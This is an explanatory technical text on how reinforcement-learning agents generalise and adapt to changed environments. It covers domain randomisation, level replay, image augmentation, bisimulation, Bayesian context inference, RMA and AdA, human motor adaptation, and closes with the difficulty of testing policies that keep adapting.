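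Training on the worst 10% of episodes instead of all of them lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5% lowered both, perhaps because each update then relied on only 12 episodes. The method also discards most of its simulated experience, which wastes a lot of time if the simulator is slow.

Learning only from bad episodes can stall a policy that hasn't yet learned to do anything well, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100. Even so, EPOpt failed when Packer and colleagues tested it with A2C, so it isn't reliable with every algorithm.

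Training also gave some protection against changes in a factor it had not varied. When Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass at 6 and varied only friction, damping and inertia, the policy still tolerated a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied too. Learning to handle one kind of disturbance can help with another that pushes the robot off course in a similar way. There is no reason to expect it to help with a reversed motor, for example, just as Malladi and colleagues' training on reversed joint axes did not help with new bodies.

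### Generated and imagined levels

Procedural generation uses the same average-case objective, with each level's random seed as the context. Training may require thousands of levels, and it doesn't prepare the agent for changes in a feature that stays fixed across them, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

A designer can also choose which levels the agent practises. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) scores earlier levels by how wrong the agent's value estimates were and replays the high-scoring ones more often, because the agent probably has more to learn from them. It also replays levels it hasn't used for a while, since their scores may be out of date.

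In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used PLR without giving the agent access to the game. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps by expert, mediocre and random players on 200 levels. They trained a world model, a network that predicts the next image from the last four images and actions, and other networks to predict rewards and the end of an episode. The agent then practised entirely on predicted images, starting from a recorded situation and continuing for a varying number of steps. Half the time the starting situation was random, and half the time PLR chose one where earlier practice had gone better than the agent predicted.

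The table shows average returns on levels that were not in the recordings. The "no world model" column gives the return of the best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings.

| Game | No world model | Imagined, random starts | Imagined, PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
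| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Training on imagined episodes with random starts was hardly better than learning directly from the recordings, so almost all of the improvement came from choosing which imagined episodes to train on.

The absolute scores are modest. Keshari measured 3.15 for random play in Heist, which is higher than any score in that row, although the two studies may have used different difficulty settings. The method also takes a lot of computation. The world model took about 10 hours to train on one graphics card, each agent took about four days, and the whole study used 180 days of computation. Güzel and colleagues note that the imagined scenes can only be as varied as the recordings. If every recorded coin lies at the right-hand end of its level, the world model has no examples of coins anywhere else to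 learn from.

### Calculating nearby environments from one

Sometimes only one training environment is available, for instance because another robot would cost too much. Chapman and colleagues show how to estimate what would have happened in similar environments if the effects of small changes are known. Their method, context sample enhancement, adjusts the next state and reward of a recorded step using derivatives with respect to the context.

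In a one-dimensional version of their simplest test, the next state is *s*′ = *s* + *a* + *c* and the reward is *s*′*c*. Suppose *s* = 1, *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, so the recorded step has *s*′ = 1.7 and a reward of 0.85. To estimate the same step for *c* = 0.6, the method moves *s*′ to 1.8 and calculates the reward as

$$0.85 + \underbrace{1.7 \times 0.1}_{\text{direct effect of } c} + \underbrace{0.5 \times 0.1}_{\text{effect through } s'} = 1.07$$

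The true reward is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, so the error is 0.01. For *c* = 0.9, the estimate is 1.73 and the true reward is 1.89, an error of 0.16. Changing *c* four times as much makes the error 16 times as large. Chapman and colleagues prove that in smooth environments the error in an action's estimated value also grows no faster than the square of the change.

On a pendulum with changing gravity and goals, the method and domain randomisation with access to the real nearby environments both beat ordinary training throughout. The method's calculated samples sometimes gave better results than the real ones. On a simulated cheetah told to run at different speeds, the method and domain randomisation did about equally well, but ordinary training did best at the highest speeds, which were furthest from the one used in training.

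These policies received the context, such as the current gravity or target speed, as an input, unlike most policies trained with domain randomisation. The calculation also needs deterministic transitions and known derivatives. It suits a gradual change in mass better than a new maze wall, which has no useful derivative.

### Altered images

Domain randomisation requires a simulator whose settings the designer can change, whereas image augmentation requires only the images. The training procedure takes a recorded step, makes an altered copy of its image by cropping, recolouring or blending it with another picture, and leaves the action and reward as they were. A common form of the training loss is

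$$\alpha\,\big(y - Q(o,a)\big)^2 + \beta\,\big(y - Q(\tilde{o},a)\big)^2$$

where *o* is the original image, *õ* the altered one, *y* the target value, and α and β are weights. Because both images share one target, the network learns to give them the same value. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, describe several variants. One averages the estimates over many altered copies, and another trains an expert with mild alterations and then has a second network copy it under strong ones.

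The benefit of image augmentation depends on which alterations the designer picks. Random cropping, for example, didn't protect Stone and colleagues' agents from even a faint video in the background. Augmentation also can't prepare a robot for longer legs, because the altered images still show how it moves with normal legs.

Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeGuV* that more varied images also make training slower and less stable. They try to limit these problems with a depth camera, which measures distances and so isn't affected by repainting. A small network uses the depth image to select which pixels of the colour image to keep, and blanks out the rest before the policy receives it. Pham and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated robot-arm tasks, and their policy also worked on a real arm without further training. Moving the camera changes the depth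 image too, so the method is better suited to changes in colour and light than to changes in viewpoint.

Bertoin and colleagues instead choose the pixels that most affect the network's value estimate, and penalise the network if removing the other pixels changes that estimate. They acknowledge that this works only if the network's early choice of pixels is reasonably good. If a Pong agent already relies on the opponent's paddle, the penalty could make it rely on the paddle more.

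### When colour marks danger

Varying a feature teaches a network to ignore it, which helps only if the feature doesn't matter. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes this condition by separating the properties that determine an image into relevant ones *x*, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones *e*, such as its texture. If the right answer is independent of *e*, training on random values of *e* encourages the network to ignore them.

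Suppose instead that colour is the only sign of danger. A game contains equal numbers of red and blue blocks of the same shape. Touching a blue block earns 1 point and touching a red one loses 10. An agent that can tell them apart touches only the blue ones and earns an average of 0.5 points per block. If augmentation repaints the blocks at random during training, the agent can no longer tell which are dangerous, and touching any block earns an average of (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 points. The best policy is then to touch none and earn nothing.

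If touching a red block loses only half a point, the agent makes the opposite mistake. Touching a block now earns 0.25 points on average, so the agent touches every block it meets, including the red ones. It would do the same in the original game, where the colours are perfectly reliable.

Road Fighter, in which brightly coloured cars are worth 1,000 points, has the same structure. A designer has to know which colours matter before choosing what to randomise. They could then repaint the road and scenery but leave the cars alone, or vary the shade of each car without making a bonus car look like ordinary traffic.

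### Using rewards to decide what matters

Bisimulation compares situations by their rewards and by what they lead to, so researchers can use it to avoid listing the irrelevant features by hand. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues turned this into a training objective called deep bisimulation for control (DBC) in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020).

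An encoder converts each image into a short list of numbers, *z*. For pairs of recorded steps *i* and *j*, the training procedure minimises

$$\Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(z_i,a_i),\, \hat{P}(z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

The first term is the distance between the two encodings, the second is the difference in reward, and *W*<sub>2</sub> is the distance between the predicted distributions of the next encodings. A separate network makes these predictions, and SAC trains the policy on the encodings.

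If two images show a walking robot in the same pose, making the same movement, in front of different backgrounds, the rewards are equal and the predicted next poses match. The target distance is therefore 0, and the encoder learns to discard the background. If the rewards are 1 and 0.2 and the next encodings are 0.5 apart, the target distance with γ = 0.99 is 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 1.295. In the game with dangerous red blocks, red and blue lead to different rewards, so training pushes the encoder to keep colour.

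On plain backgrounds, a method that learned to reconstruct whole images usually did best. With natural videos in the background, DBC did much better than the alternatives. It also handled these videos without further training when it had been trained only on moving coloured circles.

Zhang and colleagues also tested driving on a simulated motorway with clouds, shadows and changing light. After 100,000 training steps, the DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC without the extra objective. DeepMDP, a related method that trains its encoder to predict rewards and the next encoding, averaged 107 metres, but its crashes were milder than DBC's.

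An encoder trained this way keeps only information relevant to the original reward. Zhang and colleagues reused an encoder from a walking task to train a robot to stand and to run. They point out that it wouldn't help a robot pick up objects, because the encoder learns to ignore objects, which don't affect the reward for walking.

The objective can't remove a shortcut that works throughout training, either. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end of the level predict the same rewards, so an encoder can satisfy the objective using either distance. If an agent has never received a reward, an encoder that gives every image the same encoding has zero loss, though it is useless.

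Later results raise doubts about how much the distances themselves contribute. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of this kind, including DBC, in 370 combinations of tasks and visual or numerical noise. SAC and DeepMDP, which don't use such distances, performed surprisingly well against them. The greyscale background videos common in earlier tests made the tasks only slightly harder, so good results on those tests are weaker evidence than they seemed.

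Researchers still use the idea. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, adds a bisimulation objective to a world model used for planning. But when Luo and colleagues trained encoders on the distance objective alone, it did very little to help the encoders filter out noise. One of the most successful methods in their comparison, SimSR, owed its results on numerical inputs largely to predicting its own next encoding and to rescaling its features.

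## Recognising a change and adapting to it

A robot that can infer from its own movements whether it is on ice or rubber can take short, careful steps only on the ice. In ordinary use, nobody tells it when the floor has changed. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers agents that learn one task after another, notes that most methods assume clear boundaries between tasks and lists learning without such boundaries as an open problem.

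### Weighing several explanations

A learner can find the boundaries by keeping several hypotheses about its current context, each with a probability. After an observation *x*, Bayes' rule favours the contexts that predicted it well:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(x \mid c')\,P(c')}$$

Suppose a robot has usually had normal legs and sometimes long ones, and it assigns some probability to having a body it has never had before. When it pushes off, its leg swings more slowly than usual.

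| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of this observation | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual body | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.29 |
| Known long-legged body | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.54 |
| New body | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.056, and dividing each by this sum gives the posteriors (which add up to 1.01 because of rounding). A second observation with the same likelihoods would raise the probability of the long-legged body to 87%.

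A new body could move in many ways, so the hypothesis of a new body makes many different observations moderately probable. It explains a movement better than the known bodies do only when the movement was improbable under all of them. If the slow swing had had a probability of only 0.01 under the long-legged body, two such swings would have raised the probability of a new body from 10% to 75%.

The priors can come from experience. *Lifelong Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Online Bayesian Inference* (2020) uses a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, in which each customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. If context *k* has occurred *n<sub>k</sub>* times in *n* periods, then

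$$P(\text{context } k) = \frac{n_k}{n + \zeta} \qquad\qquad P(\text{new context}) = \frac{\zeta}{n + \zeta}$$

Eight periods with the usual body, one with long legs and ζ = 1 give exactly the priors in the table.

### Splitting one task and merging two

If ζ is too high, the learner may split one context into several and waste experience. Suppose it needs 600 steps to learn to control a body and has collected 1,800 steps with a single body. If it divides them equally among four supposed bodies, each model gets only 450 steps, which is too few.

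If ζ is too low, the learner may merge contexts that need different behaviour. For example, if a game swaps its left and right controls every hour, a learner that treats both versions as the same context has the wrong habit after each swap and must overwrite it.

The policy determines how different two bodies must be before they need separate treatment. The pendulum controller with a gain of 15 does not need to distinguish the two rods, but the one with a gain of 10.3 would benefit from detecting the change.

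A learner can also separate the parts of a context that have changed from those that haven't. *Before We Adapt* (2026) distinguishes an environment's layout from the rules that determine how it responds. If only the layout changes, an agent could keep its knowledge of the rules, as EMPA did, instead of learning a new model from scratch.

### Detecting a change and choosing a model

A simple change detector adds up evidence against the current context. The CUSUM method keeps a running total,

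$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_t)}\right)$$

and reports a change when *S* passes a threshold. In the example, each slow swing favours long legs over normal ones by 0.3 to 0.02, which adds about 2.7. With a threshold of 5, the robot reports a change after two slow swings. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the response to a real change.

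*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) uses a version of CUSUM that tracks several measurements at once. Under its assumptions, the method detects changes with the shortest expected delay while keeping the rate of false alarms below a chosen limit. The best action for detecting a change may not earn the most reward, and *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats this trade-off as part of the control problem.

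Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes*, built a learner that keeps a separate model of the physics for each context. It repeats five steps:

1. It plans an action with the current model and records how the state changes.
2. It calculates how well each stored model, and a possible new one, predicts that change. The prior favours the model from the previous step, so that the learner doesn't switch too readily.
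3. It assigns the step to the most probable model, adding a new model if that one wins.
4. It updates the chosen model and leaves the others alone.
5. Once a new model has enough data, it compares that model's predictions with those of the older ones and merges models that are nearly the same.

The team tested this learner on swinging up a pole with four combinations of mass and length, on a half-cheetah whose torso mass alternated between 14 and 34, and on driving among cars with different destinations. The learner received no signal when conditions changed. It added models for new conditions and returned to old ones when familiar conditions came back, though with some delay. Without the merging step, it accumulated redundant models.

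The method needed about 600 steps to learn each version of the pole task, compared with around 1,500 that Xu and colleagues cite for a neural network. But its reward fluctuated after each switch to new conditions, because the new model started with no data. A single model trained on all the conditions together did not get noticeably worse when the pole changed, but in the driving task, a single neural network kept colliding with another car during left turns. Separate models were more useful in the driving task, where the conditions required very different behaviour.

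The method assumes that each set of conditions lasts for a while. If the learner starts another model before it has enough data for the last one, it merges the unfinished model into a similar one. It could therefore miss a patch of ice that the robot crosses in a few steps.

### Inferring the body from half a second of movement

A robot can estimate its context as a short list of numbers instead of choosing among separate models. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used this approach for a four-legged robot. Its training has two stages, both in simulation.

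In the first stage, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the conditions, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor. A network compresses them to eight, which the policy receives along with the joint readings and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains this network and the policy together.

A real robot can't look up the exact friction or its motor strength, so the second stage trains another network to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 steps, or half a second, of movement. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently when the floor is slippery or the load is heavy. During training, the simulated robot walks using the network's imperfect estimates, so the data include stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the estimate updates 10 times a second, but no weights change.

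In training, the load ranged from 0 to 6 kilograms, friction from 0.05 to 4.5, and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal. The simulated tests used slightly wider ranges, such as loads of up to 7 kilograms, and drew new conditions from them about once a second.

| Controller | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy for all conditions, trained with domain randomisation | 62.4% |
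| Policy using estimates of the original physical values | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation network | 52.1% |
| Policy adjusted after 40,000 steps of practice | 41.7% |

Estimating the original physical values worked less well than estimating the eight numbers they were compressed into. Two combinations of load and motor strength can have the same effect on a leg, and a robot doesn't need to tell them apart if the same action suits both. The method that practised first did worst because the conditions kept changing faster than it could adapt.

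The real robot weighed 12 kilograms and could usually carry a 12-kilogram load, twice the largest load in training. It crossed an oily patch in 90% of attempts and descended outdoor stairs in 70%, although the simulator had no stairs. In the indoor tests of load, steps and soft surfaces, Kumar and colleagues ran at most five trials per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

The robot had no camera to detect the oil, so its estimates changed only after its feet began to slip. Its knee torques then settled at a slightly higher level and it recovered its rhythm. The robot sometimes failed when it dropped suddenly on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs.

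Chiappa and colleagues tested the same method on their simulated robots with resized limbs. When body measurements varied by up to 50% in both training and testing, RMA scored 966 on the ant, compared with 974 for a policy given the exact measurements, and 730 on the hopper, compared with 919. Half a second of movement therefore gave enough information for the ant but not quite enough for the hopper. When the team trained the same kind of history network directly from reward instead of in two stages, training became unstable for the ant and the walker.

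### Learning how to use several attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to improve over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. RL², the method with memory that Packer and colleagues tested, is an example. The agent attempts one task several times, keeping its memory between attempts, then starts another task with its memory cleared. Training aims to maximise the total reward across all attempts at a task, so an action that brings little reward at first can be worthwhile if it reveals how to get more later.

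Suppose an agent gets six attempts at each task. One of two buttons gives 10 points and the other gives none, and the correct button changes only between tasks. An agent without memory averages 5 points per attempt, or 30 per task. An agent that remembers the result of its first press averages 5 points on that attempt and gets 10 on each of the other five, for an average total of 55. Training for reward can therefore produce an agent that experiments and remembers the results.

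*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied this idea on a very large scale. Its agent, AdA, sees a simulated three-dimensional world through a first-person camera. Hidden rules may make two objects vanish or turn into others when they touch, so the agent has to experiment. AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The training procedure selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, which worked much better than choosing them at random.

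The team froze AdA's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of the tasks, and it kept improving with up to 13 attempts, more attempts than it ever had in training. On its first attempt, AdA did as well as an agent trained only for single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made its initial behaviour worse.

AdA and human players also tried 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved over a similar number of attempts, though the people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Some people solved a task that AdA did not, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in AdA's training. AdA's ability to adapt also depended on its type of memory. A standard recurrent network adapted poorly, while networks that could look back at particular earlier moments did much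 better.

AdA's training environment reset after each attempt, so AdA learned to act as if a reset would follow, but a delivery robot that breaks a vase on its first attempt doesn't get one.

### Robots that learn from context in 2026

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) surveys systems that change their behaviour in response to a demonstration, an instruction or a correction, without changing their weights. Like RMA, they need enough prior skill to carry out the new behaviour. But a demonstration mainly shows the robot what its task is, whereas RMA has to infer how the robot's body and the ground will respond.

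Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, illustrate how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. In their example, a robot's gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Each cause calls for a different correction, and several things may have changed at once. A context learner that considers only different weights for the cup would have no correct hypothesis to choose.

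### Evidence from human movement

People also seem to infer contexts when they learn movements. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* gives the example of lifting an unfamiliar object. Before touching it, a person guesses from its size and texture whether it is heavy or light, then confirms or corrects the guess on feeling its weight.

*Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) describes this process with a model called COIN. The model keeps a separate memory for each known context. After every movement, it updates the probability of each known context and of a new one, then combines the memories in proportion to those probabilities.

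Suppose the usual context needs no sideways force, a second context needs 10 units, and the model predicts that a new context will need none. With the priors from the robot example, the person applies 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit. After the update, the person applies about 5.4 units, although neither memory has changed. Heald and colleagues call this change in behaviour "apparent learning", as opposed to "proper learning", which creates or changes a memory.

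In the first experiment, eight people held a robotic handle and reached for a target 12 centimetres away. After 50 normal reaches, they made 125 reaches while the handle pushed their hand sideways, then 15 while it pushed the other way. By then, their compensation for the first push had almost disappeared. For the next 150 reaches, the handle kept the hand on a straight path and measured the sideways force each person applied. The participants briefly began compensating for the first push again, although it was no longer there.

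The older dual-rate model can also explain this. It assumes that people have one memory that changes quickly and another that changes slowly. When the fast memory of the second push fades, the slow memory of the first shows again in their movements.

To compare the explanations, the researchers had eight other people make two more reaches with the original push early in the final stage. Under the dual-rate model, compensation should rise and quickly fade. Under COIN, the two pushes are strong evidence that the first context has returned, so compensation should come back strongly and last. The compensation lasted until the end of the experiment. COIN fitted the data better for six of the eight people in each group, even after a penalty for having more parameters.

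Another 24 people learned to associate two visual cues with pushes in different directions. When the researchers paired a cue with the wrong push, people updated their memory for a context by an intermediate amount, which suggests that they divided what they learned between the two contexts according to how likely each was. Xu and colleagues' learner instead assigns each step to a single model.

The model also reproduced three earlier findings without being refitted to them. People adapt to a push faster the second time, adapt more slowly to a push after long practice with the opposite one, and learn more from a single error when pushes tend to persist.

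These three findings alone don't prove that people infer contexts. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* points out that models with several learning rates, or rates that change with experience, can explain many of the same effects. The lasting recovery after two pushes is more specific evidence for COIN, but it comes from only eight people.

COIN can also merge contexts when a change is gradual, so a push that grows slowly changes an existing memory instead of creating a new one, as an abrupt push does. Heald and colleagues use this to explain why people take longer to return to normal after a gradual push ends. A robot that learned this way might update its model of a joint as it slowly wore, then move badly after a mechanic replaced it.

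### Mistakes before adaptation

An agent that learns about its context from the results of its actions has no results to learn from when it takes its first action. The algorithm in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) sets its estimate of the context to zero until it has recorded a step.

One task is to drive a car up a hill with varying engine power, where negative values reverse the controls. The total reward over training was 1,722 for a policy with no information about the power, 510,677 for one that inferred it, and 1,104,599 for one that received the true value. But during training, the inferring policy could use steps recorded in earlier episodes with the same power. In a new environment it has only steps from the current episode, so the training figures don't fully reflect the reward lost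 by starting without information.

The delay matters more when errors grow quickly. When the controller with a gain of 10.3 gets the longer rod, a small lean grows by only about 19% during the half-second of history that RMA uses, which leaves time to raise the gain. A robot that has stepped off a ledge may have less than half a second to adapt.

An agent can lose less reward by starting cautiously. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section takes short strides for the first tenth of each episode, then identifies the floor and switches to long strides if it is dry. On a dry floor it would earn 98 points, a tenth of the 80 for short strides plus nine-tenths of the 100 for long ones. On ice it would still earn 70. Its average would be 95.2, better than either fixed policy, without lowering the worst case. This works only if the robot can tell which floor it is on while taking short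 strides.

AdA's scores include only the reward from the last attempt, so they leave out any reward lost to exploration in earlier attempts. That is reasonable when the earlier attempts are harmless practice, but not when mistakes in any attempt matter, as they do for a robot carrying glass.

### Checking a policy that keeps changing

Adaptation also makes a policy harder to test. RMA and AdA have fixed weights, so a tester can examine the same network that people will use, but its behaviour depends on earlier events. If a robot can cross five kinds of floor, a journey with ten stretches has almost 10 million (5<sup>10</sup>) possible sequences. RMA limits this problem because its estimates depend on only half a second of movement. AdA's memory covers about four minutes, so many more events can affect what it does next.

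If a policy's weights keep changing, a successful test applies only to an earlier version of the policy. New learning may also damage old skills, and Gao and colleagues say this question arises for any robot that adapts. They distinguish updating an estimate during use from updating the weights, and say new weights need validation before release.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a different ideal, a learner that receives no task labels or boundaries, never returns to a saved starting state, and keeps updating throughout a single uninterrupted lifetime. Such a learner could change between a safety test and its next action. Testing each update before using it would interrupt learning, unless the robot kept acting with an approved policy while a separate copy learned and was tested.
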